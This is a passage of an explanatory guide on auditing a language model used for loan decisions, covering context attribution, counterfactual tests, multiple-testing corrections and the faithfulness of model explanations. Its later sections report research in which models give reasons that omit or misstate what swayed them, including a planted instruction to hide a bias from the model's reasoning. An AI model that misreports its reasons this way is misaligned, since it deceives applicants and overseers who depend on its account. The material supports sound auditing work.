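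To judge a method's accuracy, researchers delete new random subsets of the context and compare the effects the method predicts with the real ones. A rank correlation of 1 means the method ranks the effects in the right order. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested three models on three collections of questions and news articles. ContextCite's correlations were between 0.77 and 0.97. *AttriBoT* (2024), which estimates the effect of removing each passage in turn and can use a smaller model to reduce computation, scored between 0.75 and 0.94. These are good results, though the measure favours methods based on deletion.

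The same researchers found that ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods performed close to chance at detecting whether a passage contained information the model had also learned in training. A low score can therefore mean either that a clause is irrelevant or that the model would have applied the same rule without it.

Newer methods mainly reduce the computation required. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses earlier results to choose which deletions to try next, which saves up to 30% of the runs. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) estimates influence from the model's attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on the others. This takes less than half the time of a single run. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of runs needed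 for a given accuracy doesn't have to grow with prompt length if the model meets a mathematical stability condition. The last two methods need access to the model's internals, so they are of little use to a lender that rents its model.

### Removing the clause from the loan case

In the invented case, only one passage reached the model, so the lender doesn't have to fit a line. The lender deletes the clause on jobs held for under 12 months and leaves the space empty so the next-ranked passage doesn't replace it. The prompt, case file and model stay the same. Over 100 runs without the clause, the model rejects the applicant 31 times, compared with 84 with it.

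That is a drop of 53 percentage points (95% interval about 41 to 65). On the log-odds scale, the rejection rate falls from 1.66 to −0.80, so ContextCite's formula would give the clause a weight of about 2.5. At these rates, at least 53 of every 84 rejections (63%) would not have happened without the clause, so the clause probably changed the outcome in her case.

This is the strongest causal finding that the lender can get with little effort. It took 100 extra runs and no access to the weights. Chance can't plausibly explain the result, whereas deleting the instruction about irregular income was inconclusive. The test is also realistic, because the model would have received the same input if the search had missed the clause. The applicant can use the result too, because the clause is a written rule, and she can argue that it is unfair or shouldn't apply to her.

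The 53 points measure the effect of the clause, not of her 8 months in the job, which stayed in the file throughout. The 31 remaining rejections must have other causes, which may include her debt and the model's own tendency to count short employment against an applicant.

### When passages overlap or interact

If the search had also returned a staff handbook page that repeated the 12-month rule, deleting only the clause might have barely changed the rejection rate.

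Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this problem with questions about long reports that stated the same fact more than once. GPT-6.1 Sol still gave 94% of its previously correct answers when they hid the passage that a benchmark listed as the source, but only 53% when they hid every copy they had found. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the correct answers survived the first test but not the second. Each model had only 25 to 32 such questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the effect was large in all four. ContextCite also had trouble with copies because it split the credit among them, which made each one look unimportant.

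The lender should therefore remove all the copies together, because any one left in could be enough to produce the same decision. Software can help find them. In this study, an automatic search for copies achieved 78% of the effect of hiding every copy by hand. The test can show that the decision depended on the rule, but not which copy the model used, which an applicant has little reason to care about.

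Interactions are harder to deal with. Suppose that, for another invented applicant, the search returns both the 12-month rule and the exemption for people who moved straight from one permanent job to another:

| Passages in the input | Rejection rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30% |
| Exemption only | 30% |
| Rule only | 84% |
| Both | 40% |

The exemption lowers the rejection rate by 44 points when the rule is present and has no effect when the rule is absent. A linear model fitted to these four rates would give the exemption a score of −22 points, which is wrong in both situations. ContextCite fits log-odds instead of percentages, but it has the same weakness. Liaw and colleagues warn that such methods can fail when pieces of text interact.

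If the search returns only a few passages, the lender can avoid the problem by testing every combination. Three passages have eight combinations, so running each one 100 times would take 800 runs. Ten passages have 1,024 combinations, so the lender would have to choose which to test, starting with any rule and exemption that refer to each other.

Removing passages from the input also can't test the effect of a passage that the search left out. If the applicant or a credit officer finds an exemption in the store that never reached the model, the lender should add it to the input and run the case another 100 times. If the rejection rate then falls sharply, the search ranking was a cause of her rejection.

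## Testing what would have changed the outcome

The clause on short employment mattered a great deal in the invented case. But the applicant can't change the lender's policy, so she will probably want to know what would have had to be different about her. A counterfactual explanation describes what change in a person's data would have changed the outcome.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed the outcome of every automated decision, favourable or not. In their example, a person with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that £45,000 would have been enough.

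### The nearest file that succeeds

Many changes would turn a refusal into an approval, including useless ones such as a salary of £10 million, so the method looks for the smallest. Call the person's data x, an altered version x′, the model's score for the altered version f(x′), and the score she needs y′. The software then solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large if the altered file misses the target score, and the second, d, measures how far the altered file is from the original. The number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. In practice, the software finds the best x′ for a low λ, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

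To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = sum over all entries k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) of an entry is the median distance of applicants' values from the median value. Dividing each change by the entry's MAD puts months and euros on one scale. If the MAD is 20 months for time in a job and €400 for monthly income, four more months counts as a change of 4/20 = 0.2, and €200 more income counts as 200/400 = 0.5. If either change would be enough to alter the outcome, the explanation uses the four months because that change is smaller. Adding up absolute differences instead of squares also tends to leave most entries unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

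The choice of distance measure can determine whether the results are usable. The researchers trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then looked for the smallest changes that would give each student an average prediction. An unscaled distance produced impossible earlier grades, such as 8.4 and −1.6. With a scaled distance, the software kept the earlier grades the same and changed the exam scores. For the two Black students in the sample, it also changed their race to white, which revealed that the network was predicting lower grades for them because of their race.

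Lawyers like this approach because the person doesn't need to understand how the model works, and the company doesn't have to hand over its formula. The statement can help her understand the decision, contest it or do better next time. It can also expose a mistake, because someone who reads that her income was £30,000 may know that it was £40,000. The Court of Justice has since accepted that this kind of explanation could be enough for a credit profile.

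### When the file is prose

The formula needs a row of numbers as input, but a prompted model's input is text, and nobody has a good measure of distance between two texts for this purpose. Deleting "never" from "has never missed a payment" changes one word but reverses an important fact in the application, while rewriting a whole cover letter may change no facts.

A search for the smallest edit that changes a decision could also produce an explanation that is true but useless. If replacing a comma with a colon happened to flip a borderline decision, that edit would be the nearest counterfactual. Image recognition has the same problem, since changes that people can barely see can make a model label a picture as something else. Wachter and colleagues rightly conclude that an altered case has to be possible as well as close to the original.

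Facts in a document are also linked. Lengthening someone's current job on a CV from 8 months to 24 affects the start date, the end date of the previous job, any gap between the two and perhaps a line about "recently joining" the company. If an editor changes only the start date, the CV contradicts itself, and the model may react to the contradiction. Changing all of these details keeps the CV realistic but alters several things at once.

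Finally, the outcome is a probability, so no sharp line separates refusal from approval. The lender has to choose a target, such as a rejection rate below 50%, and run each candidate file dozens of times to see whether it meets that target. The original search was fast because it used the network's internal gradients, which show how the score responds to small changes in each input. A lender with a rented model can only try one file after another. Auditors of language models therefore usually test a list of specific changes rather than search for the nearest one.

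### Using a second model as the editor

Editing thousands of files by hand is slow, so researchers often have another language model do it. In the method of Matton and colleagues, this second model lists the distinct facts, or "concepts", in a case, along with each one's current value and plausible alternatives. It then writes a version of the case for each alternative, changing only that concept, and other versions that leave the concept out. The researchers run each version through the model under test several times and compare the answers. They assume that each concept can change without the others, which is reasonable for a candidate's age and gender but not for age and years of experience.

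Models used to edit inputs need close supervision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* instructs the editing model to alter only the clause that states the concept, add no new facts about anyone, and check the result for contradictions. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) describes an automatic check that rejects any rewritten CV missing a required fact or listing a skill the candidate doesn't have.

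Another safeguard is to edit as little of the document as possible. *Beyond the Name* (2026), which tests whether models react to signs of ethnicity in CVs, varies only the "Additional Information" section and keeps everything before it identical to the last character. Each condition has two independently written texts, so a result that comes from one writer's phrasing should not appear in both. A control version has no sign of ethnicity. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) adds or removes qualifications and, since answers vary from run to run, sends each of 210 CVs to each of four models 20 times, even at a temperature of 0.

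### Every edit also changes the wording

If changing a patient from a man to a woman in a medical question changes a model's answer, the cause may be the patient's gender or just the new wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) compared the two effects. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 exam questions changed 14.9% of the answers given by the model DeepSeek-R1. Merely rewording one sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone could have been mistaken for strong evidence of gender bias.

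They recommend comparing each edit with a neutral paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text, because paraphrases that alter more of the text change more answers. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text altered rose from 5% to 60%. Rerunning the unedited file, which Ul Haq and colleagues call a "null counterfactual", measures only the model's randomness. In one of Yang's experiments, 14 of 24 effects were larger than that randomness, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

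The comparison can still detect real effects. On short biographies, changing the gender to female made two models slightly less likely to answer "professor" rather than "nurse", although the shift was too small to change many answers. But a paraphrase may alter the meaning, which would make the test too strict. If an effect fails the test, an auditor should conclude that it is indistinguishable from the effect of rewording, not that the fact had no influence. Yang and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's 2023 discrimination tests on two Llama models, and none of the 14 demographic differences passed. This doesn't refute the original result, which concerned Claude 2.

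A related problem is that the model editing the text may make changes it wasn't asked for. Asked to make a letter more formal, it may also correct the spelling and cut a paragraph, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the effects of all these changes to formality. *RATE* (2024) proposes a correction, developed for the models that score answers during AI training. The editing model rewrites the text, then rewrites that version to reverse the requested change, and the researcher compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both have been through the editing model, so its incidental changes cancel out on average. Without the correction, the estimates were substantially biased.

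Much of this concerns free text. If a loan file lists each fact on its own line, ordinary software can replace "8 months" with "12 months" without changing anything else.

### Testing the tests

We can only check whether a method finds the right causes if we already know them. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, therefore created the documents themselves. For their CV test, they wrote equations linking facts such as a candidate's gender, education, work experience and quality, and had GPT-4o turn each set of facts into a personal statement. To make a counterfactual, they changed one fact, used the equations to update everything that depended on it, and had GPT-4o write a new statement from the same template. The reference effect is the difference between a model's answers to the two statements.

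They then compared eight explanation methods on five models, using CVs, medical forum posts and interviews about violence at work. Counterfactuals edited by a language model did poorly, with an average error of 0.55, where 0 is perfect, and ordered the effects of two changes correctly 49% of the time, which is about chance. The best method had an error of 0.34 and got the order right 74% of the time. It searches a collection of existing, unedited documents for one that resembles the original but differs in the relevant fact.

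In an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews, edits by a model did better than this kind of matching. People had written that benchmark's reference versions by making small edits, which a language model is good at imitating. In *LIBERTy*, changing one fact changes others, and the editing model has to infer how.

This counts less against the loan tests, because the *LIBERTy* effects include the knock-on changes, which a lender wants to exclude when it changes one entry and holds the rest fixed. But anyone testing "what if she had more experience?" on a whole CV has reason to be cautious. Race was among the three strongest influences on GPT-4o's assessments of CVs, and even the best method failed to rank it in the top three.

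In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested their method by secretly instructing a model to favour or penalise certain loan applicants and to keep this out of its reasoning. The method detected 34 of the 40 planted biases and got the direction right each time. A quality check, which discards a factor if the edits alter too much else, removed 42% of the candidate factors. Some odd files still got through, such as one for an applicant with a Hispanic name and a Hindu affiliation.

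In a test on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, five of seven models approved women slightly more often than men with the same finances, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Two models also favoured a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. These are averages, so the effect on some borderline applicants could be much larger.

### Many true answers

Even a perfectly accurate test leaves the lender to choose what to tell the applicant. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), explanations that give necessary reasons are short but don't exist for every decision, while those that give sufficient reasons always exist but can be very numerous. A refused applicant might have succeeded with more time in their job, a smaller loan, a higher income or some combination of these, and each of these explanations would be true.

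In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue that this gives the decision-maker a good deal of unchecked power. For instance, a lender could recommend changes that would qualify an applicant for its most profitable loan without mentioning what would get her a lower interest rate. Picking the mathematically "nearest" change doesn't avoid the problem, because the scale used to compare changes depends on whose data the lender uses. One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and a competitor's with $10,000, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice.

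They also doubt that people can act on the advice as given. Someone who learns that she needs a higher income may move to a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment and gets her refused again. If she waits for a raise instead, her income and length of employment both increase, and she may need less extra income than the explanation stated. The change may also be bad for her in other ways. For example, staying in a job to get a loan could mean giving up better health insurance elsewhere. Higher values don't always help either, since a model could favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five.

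The lender could give the applicant several different counterfactuals and let her pick, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, or offer an interactive tool in which she can try changes herself. Barocas and colleagues think these are the most promising remedies, but expect companies to resist them because enough answers would let someone reconstruct the model. That concern is weaker for a prompted system than for a scoring formula, because a few hundred loan decisions aren't enough to reconstruct a large language model, although a competitor might learn something about the lender's policy from them.

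At a minimum, they want companies to disclose how they chose the explanation. This seems hard to object to, and it takes a sentence or two.

They also discuss a suggestion by Wachter and colleagues that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the change gets the loan even if the model has changed in the meantime. A lender with a prompted system would have trouble keeping that promise. The provider may have withdrawn the model by the time the applicant reapplies, and even the original model would sometimes reject the improved application. The lender would need a credit officer willing to overrule the model.

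### Three changes to the loan file

In the invented case, the lender makes three changes to the applicant's file, one at a time, and runs each version 100 times. The model, the prompt and the rest of the file stay the same.

| Change to the file | Rejections in 100 runs | Drop in percentage points | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | | |
| 12 months in her job instead of 8 | 22 | 62 | 51 to 73 |
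| A postcode in a different district | 66 | 18 | 6 to 30 |
| Half as much existing debt | 82 | 2 | −8 to 12 |

Four more months in her job would have made the biggest difference. At these rates, at least 62 of every 84 rejections (74%) would not have happened. In both versions, the search retrieves the clause on jobs held for under 12 months and the model reads it, but with the extra four months the clause no longer applies to her.

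The lender shouldn't add these 62 points to the 53 it found by deleting the clause, because the total would be 115 and there were only 84 to explain. The clause and the 8 months mostly act together, so removing either one removes their joint effect, and adding the two results counts that effect twice.

The lender can usefully tell her that her chances would be much better if she applied again in four months, but it can't honestly write that she "would have been approved". It could write that the system would have rejected her about 22 times in 100 instead of 84. Before advising her, it should also test 10, 11 and 18 months, since the model's decisions may not change exactly at the policy's 12-month threshold.

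The lender's letter gave existing debt as a reason for the refusal, but halving the debt made no detectable difference. Her short employment may have masked the effect of the debt, so the lender should also halve the debt in the 12-month version. If that makes no detectable difference either, the lender has no good evidence that the debt mattered.

Changing the postcode lowered the rejection rate by 18 points, with an interval that excludes zero, even though the prompt told the model to disregard where the applicant lives. The model may be reacting to a particular string of digits, so the lender should try several postcodes from each area, as in a paraphrase test, before concluding that the model is responding to the district.

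### Is the postcode result realistic?

Real models have behaved similarly. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models two versions of mortgage applications that American lenders had refused, with the applicant's finances unchanged. One version had the applicant's own neighbourhood, which always had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population, and the other had a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four models refused significantly more applications when the neighbourhood was the minority one. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications with Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of the same applications with mostly white ones.

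The researchers then told the models that neighbourhood must not influence the decision. This cut Llama's average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but Qwen's rose slightly, from 4.1 to 4.6. Telling the models to act as fair-lending examiners widened the gap for both Llama models.

These models had only 7 to 8 billion weights, and a lender would probably use a much more capable one. They also had no credit scores or employment histories, which may have made them rely more on the neighbourhood. The input stated the percentage of minority residents outright, whereas the invented lender's model sees only a postcode and would need to have learned something about the district. So the study makes the 18 points believable but doesn't show how large such an effect would be in a current system.

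The lender can't rely on tests of other models to settle this, because a result applies only to the version tested, whether or not it shows bias. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) sent pairs of matched CVs to 14 models released over three years and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between older and newer generations.

### Choosing the factors before seeing the results

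If the lender had tested only employment and debt, it could have told the applicant, "If you had been in your job for 12 months, our system would probably have approved you." That explanation would have been accurate, helpful and easy to understand, but she would not have learned about the postcode.

A lender can leave out the postcode without being dishonest. Counterfactual explanations are supposed to help people act, so lenders naturally test things applicants can change, and it makes little sense to advise someone to move house for a €3,000 loan. The method can also hide the postcode even when the lender tests it. If the lender counts only changes that bring the rejection rate below 50%, a new postcode is left out because it lowers the rate only to 66%, even though at least 18 of every 84 rejections (21%) depended on the postcode. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that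 leaves a protected characteristic such as race unchanged is no evidence that the characteristic was irrelevant. Barocas and colleagues worry that applicants will believe the outcome was within their control.

The lender can limit its advice to what the applicant can change, but to explain the decision it should test everything that might have mattered, and it should list those things before running any tests. For a short file, the list can include every entry. It should always include whatever the refusal letter cites, whatever the prompt forbids, and anything that could stand in for a characteristic protected by discrimination law. The lender should also fix the replacement values in advance, because otherwise it could keep trying postcodes until it found one that made no difference.

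A second model can suggest factors that staff would overlook. In the system built by Arcuschin and colleagues, this model reads a sample of the applications but none of the decisions before it suggests factors, so it can't choose them to fit a result. That is how the system found the preference for formal writing, which few people would have thought to look for. But no test can reveal a factor that neither the staff nor the model thought of.

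Testing more factors produces more false alarms. If 20 factors make no difference and the lender accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. If the postcode had no effect, a gap as large as 18 points would turn up about 0.3% of the time. That is significant with three tests, where the limit is 1.7%, but narrowly misses significance with 20, where the limit is 0.25%.

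The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Agarwal and colleagues used, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings, rather than the chance of having any. The lender ranks its results from least to most likely to be chance, and gives the result in position k a limit of 5% × k / (number of tests). It accepts the last result in the ranking that is within its limit, and every result above that one. If the postcode came second of 20, after employment, its limit would be 0.5% and it would pass.

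These corrections protect the lender from false alarms, but a lender that doesn't want to find a postcode effect could misuse them. It could add 17 irrelevant entries to its list and report that only employment was "statistically significant". The lender should therefore put forbidden and protected factors on a separate short list with its own correction, and publish the raw rejection rates next to the verdicts. If a result is still in doubt, repeating the test with fresh runs is much better than arguing about thresholds. Another 400 runs of each version would shrink the margin of error on the postcode result from 12 points to about 6.

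If the effect holds up, the problem extends well beyond this applicant, because the lender uses the same prompt and model for everyone in the district. The lender should also swap the postcodes in a large sample of past applications, since testing her file alone can show that the postcode counted against her, but not how many of her neighbours were also refused loans because of it.

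## Asking the model for its reasons

The lender needed 400 runs to measure how the invented applicant's job, debt and postcode affected her result, but asking the model why it rejected her would have taken seconds. A language model almost always answers such a question, usually in terms that a credit officer would accept, so the lender needs to know how much to trust the answer.

If the model wrote a reasoning trace before its verdict, the lender can look there for reasons. The lender can also ask the model afterwards for a self-explanation, which is the model's own account of why it made the decision. Neither necessarily matches the computation that produced the decision.

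Even when a trace influences the verdict, the file is still in the input, so the postcode could affect the verdict directly and leave no sign in the trace. The postcode could also affect the trace itself. The model might write "8 months is too short" about an applicant from one district and "8 months is acceptable for such a small loan" about an applicant from another. The trace would then help to produce the verdict, but someone reading it could not tell that the postcode had played a part.

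A self-explanation that follows the verdict cannot have caused it. The model has no log of its reasons to consult, so it takes the file, the verdict and the question as input and computes a likely continuation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) probably goes too far in arguing that models therefore have no access to the processes behind their outputs. While the earlier text remains in the input, the model can draw on the internal values it computed for that text, so some information about the decision is within reach. But standard training does little to encourage accurate reports of that information. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting how it would behave in a separate conversation.

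### The first experiments

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that models could write convincing reasoning that left out what had influenced their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In one test they reordered the options so that the right answer to every example was "(A)". The models then often chose (A) for the new question too, and wrote reasoning that supported it but never mentioned the reordering. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that influences like this reduced accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

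*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to nine influences on GPT-3.5. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the model chose it 23 percentage points more often. When the prompt contained a bad argument for a wrong answer, the increase was 67 points. The researchers read 1,040 responses in which GPT-3.5 or a retrained version of it had gone along with such an influence. A few mentioned the user's suggestion or the argument, but none mentioned any of the other influences. On one set of exam questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's responses gave logically valid reasoning for the answer the prompt had pushed, so close reading would often not have revealed the influence.

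Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's written reasoning affected its answer at all. A model with 175 billion weights reasoned through eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers then cut the reasoning short at various points and made the model answer from what was left. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

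The researchers also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of an invented people own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the people do. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% there, the model calculated 6% and picked the option of 4.67%. It had followed the altered reasoning even though the question still contained the right figure.

Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording it made little difference, so the benefit of reasoning seemed to come from its content rather than from extra computing time or a code hidden in the wording. On seven of the eight sets, a smaller model relied on its reasoning more than the large one, perhaps because the large one could often reach its answer without it.

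A loan decision based on a short file is probably more like the school science questions than the algebra problems, since a capable model can decide without written reasoning. But Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning can be accurate even if it didn't affect the answer. Their tests measure how much a model uses its written reasoning, and a model could follow that reasoning closely even if the reasoning left out the postcode.

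### Do reasoning models mention what influenced them?

Developers have since trained models to write long traces before answering, but these traces can still omit what influenced the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked only at cases where the hint had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lender shouldn't assume that a long trace discloses what influenced the answer.

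Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 70% of them. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to the size of the model. It also depended on the hint:

| Hint | Cases in which the trace acknowledged it |
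|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 54% |
| A data tag attached to the question contains the answer | 70% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 78% |
| Someone obtained the answer through unauthorised access | 79% |

These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 75% in Young's study, almost double its earlier 39%, perhaps because his hints were more explicit and his definition of acknowledgement was broader. Judging the same responses a second way raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%. Young also compared only one run with each hint to one run without it, so he may have counted some answers that would have changed anyway, in which case the trace had no effect of the hint to acknowledge.

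The difference between the trace and the final answer was larger. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87% of the traces but only 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation, since the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and a short reply has little room for anything else. Whatever the reason, a rejected applicant normally sees only the final answer, and the lender may not see the full trace either, because many providers of closed models don't release it.

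Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, with a reasonable-looking argument each time. The rate reached 13% for one model but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The contrast with the 25% and 39% from the hint tests is less surprising given that those tests count only cases in which something has already swayed the model, while these figures cover ordinary questions, most of which probably had no hidden influence to report.

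When a lender has both a trace and a later self-explanation, the two may disagree. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein, or the equivalent obvious choice, appeared more than 99% of the time. The researchers then planted a thought at the start of the trace, such as that the model should avoid Einstein because pseudoscientists had misused his name. After that, the obvious choice appeared in only 7% to 44% of the lists, depending on the model.

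When the researchers asked why it was missing, Qwen3-235B gave the planted reason 71% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 35% and Qwen3-8B 14%. When the planted reason was more disturbing, hatred of humans, the rates fell to 18%, 5% and 1%. The models usually gave a more respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a variety of fields. One of the rare admissions referred to the private thinking section, so at least that model still had the planted text in its input. A model might treat planted text differently from text it wrote, but a lender that has the original trace should be wary of using a later self-explanation.

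*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that newer models are less easily swayed by hints, which leaves all the hint tests with less and less to measure. Loan files also don't contain leaked answers, so a lender learns more by comparing the ordinary facts the model cites in a case with the ones that affect its answer.

### Reasons cited and effects measured

Matton and colleagues measured how much changing or removing each fact in a question affected the model's answers, and how often the model's explanations implied that the fact mattered. They then calculated the correlation between the two measures, which is 1 if explanations cite facts in proportion to their effects and about 0 if there is no relation.

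One question described two volunteers at a bake sale, a low-income man asking for help with the measurements and a rich man double-checking the oven temperature, and the model had to choose which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always replied that it could not tell. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the model often chose the man who had asked for help. It had attributed its caution to the question's ambiguity, but the question was just as ambiguous without that information. The researchers suspect that safety training had made the model careful when a question mentioned social groups, in which case its explanations left out an influence that was meant to prevent harm.

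In a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07 on its answer. The explanations never cited her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect of any fact, 0.32. A doctor checking the explanation would have had no reason to object, since vital signs matter to a diagnosis.

On the social questions, the correlations were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On the medical questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. Each set had only 30 questions, so the figures are rough. The plausible range for GPT-4o's medical correlation ran from 0.05 to 0.65. These models are also old now. Still, a correlation of about 0.5 would mean a lender can learn something from the reasons a model cites but can't rely on any particular one.

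The loan and hiring experiments of Arcuschin and colleagues are closer to the lender's problem. The researchers identified which details changed a model's decisions and checked whether its reasoning cited them. They called an influence unverbalised if it had a significant effect but the model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where it flipped the decision, and they found such influences in every model they tested.

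Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It justified both decisions with the same debt-to-income ratio, describing it as an insurmountable problem in the rejection and as outweighed by good credit in the approval. Either explanation would have seemed sensible to someone who read it alone. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12% of the cases where the decision flipped.

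In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women without citing gender, and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names without citing race. One model also favoured Spanish speakers for a job whose description didn't mention languages. The researchers stress that such results are possible cases to audit, not findings of discrimination. An unmentioned factor could be legitimate, and the edits may have changed more than intended.

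Models differ in how often they mention a factor. GPT-4.1 mentioned one factor related to race in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes wrote that demographic details were noted but irrelevant. The researchers' software often counted this as mentioning the factor, which is fair if the aim is to alert a reader. But a statement that a factor is irrelevant can be false. If the loan model wrote "I am disregarding the postcode, as instructed", its reasoning would mention the postcode but still misreport its effect.

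For a lender, the mention of a factor in a trace is better evidence than its absence. Searching stored traces for postcodes, names and nationalities takes almost no effort, and any hit is a good reason to run a test. The lender still needs the test if the search finds nothing.

### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

An applicant might prefer to ask how many more months in her job would have been enough. This is a question about the model's own behaviour, and Mayne and colleagues found that models answer such questions badly.

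The researchers used cases simple enough that they could check every possibility. In one, a model had to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected the model's prediction for all 1,920 combinations, so they knew exactly where it changed. They then asked the model to alter a case so that it would have predicted the opposite, and tested the altered case in a new conversation. They repeated this with house prices and heart disease, for seven models.

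When the researchers set no further condition, the altered cases nearly always produced the opposite prediction, but the changes were much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time but overshot by an average of 16% of the whole range of cases for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. Asked to turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and four floors, in 46% of cases. That answer is true, but it gives very little information about where the model's prediction changes.

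When asked for the *smallest* sufficient change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task.

In the 30 traces the researchers read from a DeepSeek model, the model treated the task as a puzzle about some external classifier and never considered how it would itself respond, which suggests why the models failed. Telling it to predict its own behaviour step by step raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%. Arithmetic was not the main problem, because o3 made no mistakes when the researchers tested it on comparing distances. Randomness was not the main problem either, because when they reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3, 91% of its failed answers failed under every wording.

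Newer models may do better, but the experiment suggests that if the lender asks its model for advice to give the applicant, an answer like "ten years in the job" would probably be true but useless, and a more useful one like "9 months" would probably be false. The lender can easily check any such claim by changing the applicant's file and running the model again, so the model's answer is at most a suggestion for what to test.

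### How explanations can help people predict a model

The evidence so far concerns what explanations leave out or get wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead measures how much they help someone predict the model's decisions in similar cases.

A model first decides a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the case and the answer and predicts what the first model will decide about another patient who differs in one or two details. It makes the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

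gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the share of wrong predictions falls from 30% to 20%, so the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%.

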